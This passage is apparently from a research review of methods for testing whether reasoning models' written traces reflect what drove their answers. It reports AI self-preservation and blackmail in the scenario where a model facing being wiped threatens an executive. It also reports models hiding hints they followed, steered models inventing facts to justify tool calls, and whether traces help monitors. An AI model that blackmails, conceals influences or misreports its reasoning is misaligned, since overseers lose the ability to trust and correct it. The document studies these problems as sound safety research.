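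The percentages are rough because Young counted keywords. For some hints, the keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "sequence" and "evaluation". A trace of several thousand tokens about DNA could easily contain "sequence" without referring to the hint. Keyword counting misses paraphrases, which is why Young calls it conservative. But it can also count mentions that aren't there, and this is more likely in long traces than in short answers.

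### Right hints and wrong hints

Anthropic wrote in its documentation for several recent Claude models that hint tests were no longer informative because the models rarely used the hints. A replication in August 2026 tested this claim on ten Claude models and twenty others. Every model still followed some wrong hints, although the newer Claude models did so less often than those in the 2025 study.

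All thirty models also acknowledged hints more often when the hint they followed was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference came from the judge's instructions, which required the trace to rely on the hint as well as mention it. Reliance is harder to see when the hint is right, because the model may also produce a sound argument for the answer. When the researchers counted any mention of the hint, the median difference fell to 21 points.

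Chance switches to the correct answer explained another part of the difference. The researchers took the questions that the model had initially got wrong, asked each one without the hint until it had been asked five times in total, and removed the roughly 41% that the model ever got right. The difference on the stricter measure then fell from 34 points to 19, though it remained for every model. The figures for right hints come from few cases, because strong models get few questions wrong, but the direction is consistent.

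The remaining difference may arise because a wrong hint conflicts with what the model works out for itself, so the model has to address the conflict in its trace, while a right hint creates no conflict. If so, tests that use only wrong hints overstate how often models acknowledge accurate information in their traces. This matters for agents because most of the information that influences a competent agent is accurate. For example, a correct price that determines a purchase without being mentioned in the trace is more like a right hint than a wrong one.

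In the replication, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed, but the judge saw only summaries of their traces, which may have left out acknowledgments. So these rates aren't comparable with those for models whose full traces are available.

### Deciding what counts as an acknowledgment

Each of these rates also depends on the classifier, the person or program that decides whether a trace acknowledges the cue. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for 38 text patterns and found acknowledgments in 74.4% of cases. The second, a lenient pipeline, accepted any trace that matched a pattern and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. It found acknowledgments in 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace treated the cue as a reason for the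 answer, and found that 69.7% did.

The overall rates conceal much larger disagreements about particular cues:

| Cue | Lenient pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Answer in metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
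| Expected answer in an automatic grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

The two classifiers agreed barely more than chance on traces involving the expert's opinion. A typical disputed trace contains a mention that the professor suggested B, then work on the problem, then a statement that the model also arrived at B. The pipeline counts the mention of the professor as an admission of influence, but Sonnet accepts that the model reached B independently and so finds no such admission.

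Young regards both readings as defensible, and the lenient count is enough for monitoring that only has to detect the presence of a suspicious cue. But in all of these cases the answer changed to match the cue, so the claim of independence is probably false in most of them. The stricter reading is therefore better if a faithful trace is one that reports what influenced the answer. This doesn't show that Sonnet is a reliable judge. It accepted the phrase "expected format" as an implicit reference to metadata, which seems generous, and Young had no human labels to check its judgments against.

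Choosing between the pipeline and Sonnet can change which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the criterion. In the August 2026 replication, Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgments than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same R1 traces, and its figure was close to Anthropic's published one. Much of the apparent disagreement about R1 may therefore come from the use of different judges.

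When acknowledgments are rare, a judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still be poor at detecting acknowledgments. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a judge that agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. Only 36% of the traces it marked as acknowledging the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the true acknowledgments.

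### Cues that arrive through tools

Hint tests usually put the cue in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cue's location makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's preference. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

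The researchers required a trace to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user, a stricter standard than mention. Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

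To test whether traces help with monitoring, Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna score how far each answer had been tailored, with and without access to the trace. They measured the chance that it would score a tailored answer above an untailored one, which would be 50% if it were guessing. With the trace, the chance was 71% to 73%. Access to the trace raised it by only 1 to 2 percentage points when the cue was in the user's message and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

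Instructions didn't reliably fix the problem. Telling models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between user and tool cues in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed largely because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without mentioning them in the trace. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning had little effect.

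Part of the gap may come from answers that the cue never influenced. Each preference had only two sides, and 43% to 58% of answers matched the user's. The researchers excluded cases in which the model already took a firm position without the cue, but some of the remaining matches could be coincidences. If tool results influenced models less, a larger share of the matches there would be coincidences, with no decision to follow the cue for the trace to record. OLMo, which had the largest gap, did follow tool cues less often. The researchers also wrote the tool call themselves, so the experiment doesn't cover agents that choose their own searches.

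Even so, the result is directly relevant to agents like the one searching for a pump, because agents often get prices and fees through tools. If an agent's trace doesn't mention a price, that is only weak evidence that the price didn't influence its answer.

### Incomplete traces and influences that need working out

Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace that omits a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything that happened in a large network, so a trace may be accurate about what it includes and still leave out the hint. A hint can also act through the content of a trace that never mentions it. To test this, they drew 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces that followed the hint would mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance approached 90% with 16 traces for the small model Gemma 3 4B. For hints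 in metadata or in marks beside the answer, more traces made little difference in the smaller models.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that traces are incomplete. But the measure rises with $k$ whenever mentions occur. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, since $1 - 0.87^{16} = 0.89$. The flat results for other hints may mean only that mentions were very rare. Drawing many samples can still help an analyst discover influences that a single trace omits.

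A stronger reply is that the cues were easy to use. A model can copy "the answer is B" without writing anything down, and Anthropic acknowledged that its questions weren't hard enough to require a trace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied models that used clues to answer questions they could not otherwise have answered. METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) reports that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. The likely reason is that a model can carry out only so many dependent steps before it produces its next token, so a longer calculation has to be carried out partly in the text.

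This helps anyone looking for elaborate misconduct, such as a plan with several stages. Traces are still unreliable records of simple influences, and the boundary between simple and complex depends on the model. The models tested by Gema and colleagues mentioned a preference less often when they had to infer it from a batch of emails than when it was stated outright, even though the inference seems like work that would leave written signs. They could presumably make the inference without writing it out, and as models improve, they may be able to do more reasoning that way.

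METR also tested whether a monitor could detect that a model had used a clue, which is possible even if the trace misstates how much the clue mattered. The pump agent probably doesn't need written steps to compare a $2 fee with a likely saving of $1, so METR's result gives little reason to expect that comparison in the trace. Planning a search across ten suppliers with different fees and uncertain prices would probably leave signs in the trace.

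### Admitted influences and ordinary ones

A trace that passes the hint test may still misdescribe how the hint influenced the answer. In one of Young's cases, the prompt supplied an answer from a stolen key, but Step-3.5-Flash's reply cited only "the provided answer key" and "the given information", so a reader would not learn that the key was stolen. A trace can also present a decisive cue as one consideration among several. The usual yes-or-no count treats this as an acknowledgment, even though the trace understates the cue's influence.

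Asking for more disclosure can produce false reports. When Mehta instructed models to check each question for hints and report them, the models reported every hint in the main experiment. But they also reported a hint 68.2% of the time when the questions contained none. In another experiment, accuracy was lower with the same instruction (27.7%, compared with 43.6% without it), and the models followed hints more often (53.2%, compared with 29.5%).

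Mehta also asked models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint. They answered yes in 99.4% of the trials without special instructions, and Mehta interprets their earlier failure to mention the hint as deliberate omission. But a model could find the hint by rereading the question, so its later answer doesn't show that it deliberately left it out earlier.

Planted cues also differ from most influences on a model because the experimenter knows they are there, they point to one particular answer, and they are usually conspicuous. Ordinary influences include the order of search results, the wording of a request and habits from training, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's bias towards "No" on simple sums. An analyst can test only factors that someone has thought to vary. Even if a model's traces mention that it followed a professor's suggestion, they may omit its preference for the first supplier in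 a list.

Nor can a test for omitted influences detect the opposite fault, a stated reason that had no effect on the decision.

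## Testing whether the stated reasons change the decision

To find out whether a stated reason affected the decision, an analyst has to change the trace and see whether the decision changes. Researchers do this by cutting the trace short and making the model answer, by deleting or editing a sentence, or by going back to a chosen sentence and having the model write the rest again many times. These methods can give different results for the same sentence, because each leaves the model different ways to reach the same decision without that sentence.

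### Forcing an early answer

In forced answering, the analyst cuts a finished trace after its first sentence, then adds the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer. The model then has to complete the answer. Repeating this after every sentence gives a series of provisional answers, which shows when the answer last changed.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied the method to several open models. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the provisional answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. These averages cover four kinds of task with very different results:

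| What the model had to produce | Answer never changed | Never changed, ignoring brief flips |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric answer to a mathematics problem | 19.4% | 23.5% |
| Search query | 53.5% | 63.0% |
| Multiple-choice answer | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Choice of tool | 97.7% | 98.8% |

Reasoning usually changed the model's answer to a mathematics problem, but the model almost always picked the same tool with or without a trace. However, each query asked for one tool from a fixed set, and the right one may often have been obvious from the request. The study did not test decisions to stop searching, which depend on what earlier searches returned.

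*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often move from changing guesses to a stable answer in a single step. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. The steps before that point still shaped the answer.

A model's confidence can also change while its answer stays the same. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's forced answer matched its most common answer after free reasoning on 67% of questions. The reasoning mainly raised the probability of the leading candidate, which a list of top answers would not show.

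Forced answering works only if the forced answer shows how far the model had got. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) points out that the model can combine earlier information while it produces the forced answer, so it may work out one that it had not reached before it was made to answer.

The method also understates the influence of early sentences, as *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) explains. Suppose a model chooses an approach in sentence 5 and does the calculation in sentence 25. Forced answers stay wrong until sentence 25, so the calculation appears to determine the answer on its own, even if choosing the approach made that calculation almost certain to follow.

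Researchers can infer little about what produced an answer from when it became available. *Drop the Act* (2026) treats these as separate questions, and notes that a valid proof can still end with a long restatement. Researchers have to change late text to find out whether it matters. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the text of steps written after the answer had apparently settled inside the model, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. They call such steps "confabulated", but they use the word only to describe the timing and leave open whether the steps serve some other function.

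### Deleting a sentence

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models, then showed the model the question with the remaining sentences and asked for an answer. They call Claude Opus 4.6-R's reasoning on medical questions decorative. The model wrote about six sentences of reasoning for each of 486 questions, and removing one changed its answer only 1.7% of the time. When they showed it the question with just one of its sentences, it recovered the answer 88.9% of the time.

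That conclusion doesn't follow from the deletions, because the question is in the prompt every time and the model can solve it again. If the model can answer without any reasoning, it will also pass the single-sentence test even when the sentence is irrelevant.

The deleted point may also remain elsewhere in the text. In the study's example, the third of 11 steps mentions a blood abnormality and the last step names the diagnosis. If only the third step is deleted, the model can still copy the diagnosis from the last one. In tests that let the model continue reasoning, it can also write the deleted point again.

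Deleting a sentence may also leave the answer unchanged because another sentence is enough to support it. If two findings point to the same disease, deleting either one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but deleting both may overturn it. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent routes to an answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them. GPT-5.4's answers about the tone of film reviews changed after 0.1% of deletions, so they conclude that it would need at least 1,000 routes. But two would be enough, because if either route can produce the answer alone, deleting a single step never changes it, and the measured rate of change is zero. Their inequality would also make 1,000 the maximum number of routes, not the minimum.

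Some of the study's high scores also look wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 88% of deletions on the film reviews, which Basu and Chakraborty take as a sign of genuine reasoning. A model guessing at random between the two possible answers would change its answer only half the time, and o4-mini still had the review in its prompt. The software probably counted missing or unreadable answers as changes.

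In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) designed a better deletion test. They used only mathematics problems that the model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without reasoning. They also removed any sentence that stated the answer or was enough by itself for the model to reach it. Then they kept deleting sentences one at a time, as long as the model still got at least four of five attempts right.

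The best method tested for choosing what to delete left an average of 18% to 31% of the sentences, depending on the model and the set of problems, counting only sentences up to the point where the model had enough to answer. So the models could do without most of the sentences, even though they clearly needed the traces as a whole. A single deletion that changes nothing therefore shows only that the sentence was unnecessary given the rest of the text, not that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

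Testing a step both with the rest of the trace intact and with the rest disturbed can reveal an effect that other steps would otherwise hide. The score in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) works this way, according to Basu and Chakraborty. By that measure, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on a set of mathematics problems still had almost no effect on the answer. Some reasoning text therefore probably has little effect on the answer, but deleting single steps is not enough to show this.

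### Planting an error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into a reasoning step instead of deleting the step. For example, they changed a number or inserted a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. They then cut everything after the error and had the model continue from there in the same turn. Basu and Chakraborty instead asked for the answer in a new turn, which encourages the model to start again from the question.

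Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU's academic questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed errors more often where it was less accurate. The type of error explained little of the difference. On BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic, wrong numbers led the model to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases.

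A model can correct a wrong figure in its reasoning trace and still use the rest of the trace. In Jia and Mu's test, the question and the correct earlier steps were still in the model's input, so it could continue from the right figure. They go too far in concluding that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning and that the trace therefore gives a monitor no information.

The study's labels are not enough to determine how the model avoided the errors. Among continuations that avoided the error, the share that a judge described as silently ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. Whether the model followed the error is much clearer, and two human annotators agreed on that in all 500 cases they checked.

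### Resampling from a chosen sentence

In resampling, the analyst keeps the prompt and the trace up to a chosen sentence and has the model write the rest again, often 100 times. The model writes the new text itself, so the result doesn't depend on how it reacts to a gap or a planted error. The analyst needs the raw trace and a way to restart the model partway through it, which generally rules out outside tests of commercial models that show only summaries.

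*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues that a single trace is not enough to explain a decision, because the model could have written many others. If an agent writes a sentence about cost and then stops searching, that trace cannot show whether the agent would also have stopped after a different sentence. Researchers can test this by sampling many continuations with the sentence and many without it, then comparing the results. Everything before the sentence is identical, and random sampling determines what the model writes next, so the comparison works like a randomised experiment.

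The importance of a sentence is a measure of how much the distribution of outcomes changes when the model writes something with a different meaning in its place. For sentence $S_i$,

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the outcome when the sentence stays, $A'_{S_i}$ is the outcome after resampling, and $T_i$ is the replacement sentence. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements that mean much the same as the original, as judged by software that compares sentences. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

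$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

A sentence's importance is zero when the distributions with and without it are identical. If an agent stops 60% of the time with the sentence and 50% without it, the importance is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.02$.

The value would be the same if the sentence had lowered the rate to 40%, because the measure ignores whether the rate rose or fell. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, and also note that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the value. They use the plain difference in the probability of the outcome, which is easier to interpret when the decision is whether to stop or continue.

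Resampling and forced answering can rank the same sentences differently. Bogdan and colleagues, who introduced the importance measure, applied both methods to 20 mathematics traces. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work were more important under resampling. A plan changes which calculations the model does, and once the plan is in place, the model often reaches the same calculation again.

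Readers are poor at guessing which sentences matter. Du and colleagues describe two sentences in one geometry trace that each raise a possible mistake. The sentence about the problem setup had no effect, but the one about a point's coordinates raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged importance from the text alone did only slightly better than chance.

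A sentence with no measured effect may still express a step that the model needs. Du and colleagues describe a model that can evaluate a logical expression correctly from any point in its trace. The model needs to work out part of the expression, but removing the sentence that does this has no effect because the model writes an equivalent one. Excluding similar replacements doesn't fully solve this, since few replacements may be left to compare.

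With thinking mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. Each resample let the model reason all the way to an answer, so the result shows that its reasoning reliably succeeds on these problems. Only forced answering could show that the model had the answer at the start, so the same point undermines Du and colleagues' description of such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins".

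### Removing an idea for good

A model may drop an idea when the analyst resamples one sentence, then return to it three sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure an idea's resilience, which is the number of rounds of resampling it survives:

1. Resample from the sentence that expresses the idea.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough to count as the same idea, resample from that sentence.
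4. Repeat until the idea no longer appears, and count the rounds.

They then calculate importance again, using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario in which a model manages a company's email under the name Alex. The model learns that an executive will wipe it at 5pm that day, and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by blackmailing him. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and resampled 100 times from every sentence.

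Statements of self-preservation in these traces had little effect on the decision, although some, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", look like a motive. They were the least resilient kind of sentence in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance once the idea was completely absent was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would shift a choice between two equally likely outcomes by two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. The simpler measure had rated all kinds of sentence about equally important.

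Macar and colleagues suggest that the model's statements about survival are closer to rationalisations than to causes. This is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive. The email about the wipe stayed in the prompt in every resample, so the threat could influence the model whether or not it wrote about survival. Testing the motive would require a prompt without the threat. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only text and behaviour and can't say definitively whether self-preservation plays a role.

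Another weakness of the stricter measure is that it selects continuations by what happened after the intervention. Those in which survival never comes up may differ in other ways, such as the model having turned to routine emails. Such a difference could make an idea look more or less important than it is.

### The weak effect of handwritten sentences

Macar and colleagues also tested whether analysts can write the replacement sentence themselves. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into traces from the blackmail scenario and a related whistleblowing scenario. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in a different context. All three kinds usually had little effect on the outcome.

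The researchers then resampled from the same points until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects than the handwritten ones, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or whistleblowing. In the blackmail traces, the model continued as if nothing had changed after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of its own.

In mathematics, the pattern of immediate reactions reversed. The model continued unchanged after 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of sentences it had written itself. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. For decisions, at least, an inserted sentence may have no effect simply because the model ignores text that doesn't fit the context.

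### Transplanting a biased trace

Resampling can also show how an unmentioned hint affects an answer. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They selected 40 questions on which the model chose that option at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

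They then removed the hint from the prompt and added the trace one sentence at a time. After each added sentence, they had the model finish the reasoning 100 times and counted how often it gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, and no single sentence accounted for most of the change. The model did not immediately reject the added reasoning, even though the prompt no longer contained the hint.

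Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They argue that the hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. If they are right, the hint works partly through the trace, even though the trace never mentions the hint.

The rising curve alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and almost any trace makes its final answer more likely as the model is given more of it. Transplanting unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise is due to the hint. The lower frequency of "Wait" is more direct evidence, because it comes from comparing hinted and unhinted runs.

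### How many resamples are enough

Outcome rates vary by chance, so small experiments can easily miss a real effect or suggest a false one. With $n$ resamples per arm (one arm with the sentence and one without), the standard error of the difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Suppose an agent stops in 60% of resamples when its reasoning includes a given sentence and in 50% when it doesn't. With 100 resamples per arm, the standard error of this difference is 7 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With 500 per arm, the standard error falls to about 3.1 points and the same gap is about 3.2 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

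Du and colleagues calculate that, when rates are near 50%, an experiment with 50 resamples per arm has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 28 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability takes about 392 resamples per arm.

Testing every sentence can also produce false positives. If none of the 300 sentences in a trace has any effect, about 15 will still appear to matter at the usual 5% threshold. Du and colleagues address this by looking for places where the outcome rate shifts and stays shifted, which lets them combine resamples from neighbouring sentences. For example, 25 sentences with 50 resamples each provide 1,250 resamples. The method can mislead when influence builds up gradually, as in the transplant experiment. In simulations of gradual change, it attributed the change to a single sentence in 67% to 81% of cases.

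Taking more resamples from one trace gives more information only about that trace. To support a claim about how an agent usually decides, researchers need resamples from many traces and many versions of the task.

### A sentence about marginal cost

Suppose the pump agent from earlier writes "Another search is not worth its cost" after its second search and then stops searching. An analyst wants to know whether that sentence affected its decision to stop.

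Resampling can help only if the agent's choices vary, and they often do. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), 16 resamples from the same point produced about three substantially different tool calls on average. The analyst also has to keep the earlier search results fixed. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for a search agent by reusing the logged record up to the point of intervention. It then deletes one document from the results and replays the rest.

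The analyst first keeps the sentence about cost and generates 500 continuations, and in 300 of them the agent stops without another search (all the figures here are invented). The analyst then removes the sentence and generates another 500. In 200 of these, the agent writes much the same sentence again, so the analyst sets them aside. The agent stops in 150 of the remaining 300. The stopping rate is therefore 60% with the sentence and 50% without it, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. At the same rates, the difference would have been 3.2 standard errors if all 500 had been usable.

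The sentence therefore probably makes stopping more likely, but the mention of cost may not be the reason. Some of the replacements will be sentences like "Let me check a third supplier", which lead to another search. The analyst should look separately at replacements that wrap up without mentioning cost, such as "That is enough to answer". If the agent also stops 60% of the time after those, any closing remark would have had the same effect.

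The idea of cost may also return later. Suppose it does in 120 of the 300 continuations, and 63 of the other 180 (35%) stop. Excluding the 120 widens the gap from 10 points to 25, but part of that increase may be an artefact of the exclusion. An agent that searches again immediately has less room to mention cost, so the remaining 180 contain too high a share of immediate searches.

The fee is the same in every resample, so the sentence's effect can't show whether the agent responds to the fee.

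## Comparing the trace with the model's internal activity

An agent's decision to stop searching could depend on a search fee even if its trace never mentions cost. When a model's weights are open, researchers can look for the fee in its internal activity. Each layer of the model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations or a hidden state. The model computes its next token from these numbers, so anything in the prompt that influences a decision must pass through them. Researchers use simple classifiers called probes to detect information in the numbers, then change the numbers and see whether the decision changes, to test whether the model uses that information.

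### What a probe can show

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many examples with known labels and records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. Suppose the label is whether the search fee is high or low. If $h$ is the hidden state, a linear probe calculates

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training the probe adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $\hat{p}$ is close to 1 for high fees and close to 0 for low ones. The language model stays the same. The researcher then tests the probe on new examples.

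A successful probe shows that a simple formula can recover the label from the hidden state, but not that the model uses this information. The fee is in the prompt, so a probe could probably recover it even from an agent that always stops after two searches. The probe may also detect something correlated with the label, such as longer prompts in the high-fee examples. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the text helps rule this out.

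A probe can also seem to detect a decision when it has detected only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, had Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers. They recorded the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate. From that state, a probe for the candidate about to appear was 97% accurate (chance was 23%), but a probe for the final answer was 22% accurate (chance was 19%). The final answer became easy to decode only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before to 86% one token before.

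Han and colleagues found the reverse when they tested Qwen3-8B on academic questions, where the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate. They had also changed the task, the token positions and the type of probe, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing the part of the hidden state that seems to carry it and seeing whether the output changes. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". Claude had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin".

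A common version of this test is called steering. The researcher adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector may be the probe's own weights, or the difference between the average hidden states for two kinds of example. A vector of similar size that points in an unrelated direction serves as a control, since any large disturbance might change the output.

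A positive result shows that the direction can influence the decision, but a negative result is harder to interpret because the model may also carry the same information in a form the edit doesn't change.

### A mismatch between explanation and mechanism

Anthropic also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. The two results combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

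The model's explanation describes the method taught in schools. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. On this account, the model resembles Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who gave a plausible theory when asked about their choice. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the model may also use paths that the method missed. But the model's explanation is at least incomplete, because it leaves out the rough estimate.

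Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so the example is weak evidence about traces written beforehand. Anthropic did find a trace that matched the internal activity when Claude solved a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The researchers found a representation inside the model of an intermediate step, computing the square root of 64. But when Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign that it had done so.

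### Decisions that a probe can predict before the trace begins

In the forced-answering experiments by Datta and colleagues, reasoning almost never changed a model's choice of tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such decisions in the hidden state just before the first reasoning token. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B two sets of requests with lists of available tools, and trained probes to predict whether the model would eventually call one. For both models and both sets, a probe had a more than 90% chance of scoring a request that led to a call above one that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

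The researchers conclude that models can encode a choice before they deliberate. But a prediction from the hidden state can be accurate because the prompt makes the choice obvious. Some requests came with no tools, and others came only with tools that didn't fit. A classifier that read only the prompt might have predicted many of the same decisions. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the hidden state adds.

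Steering gives stronger evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a "tool vector", the difference between the average hidden states for "tool" and "no tool", and added it to the model's activations or subtracted it. With reasoning on and steering at its strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of requests and whether the vector was added or subtracted. A vector from an unrelated task reversed none. The tool vector can therefore influence the decision, but the researchers applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote the trace, so the experiment doesn't show that the decision was fixed before the trace began.

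The traces often supplied reasons for the reversed decision. Qwen3-4B normally declined a request to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. Under steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. For one set of requests, two language models judged how Qwen3-4B's traces had changed, and they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had produced a tool call. In 53 of those, they found that the trace invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call. The stated reasons were plausible, but the decision had changed because of a vector the researchers had added.

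Other decisions become decodable only late in the trace. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that can act or abstain. Through the first three quarters of the trace, probes scored 64% to 68% on the same measure, barely above the 63% of a text-only baseline. At the end of the trace they scored 98%, but the paper points out that the hidden state may by then simply contain information copied from the written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids that problem by probing before the first reasoning token. It also randomises which answer carries the letter A, so that the probe has to identify the answer rather than its letter.

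### When a model needs a tool

Whether a model should call a tool depends on what it can do without one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured tool necessity separately for each model. They had four models answer 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions ten times each without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model on a question if the model failed at least once. They then offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it.

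| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: not needed, called | Arithmetic: total mismatch | Factual: total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 32.8% |

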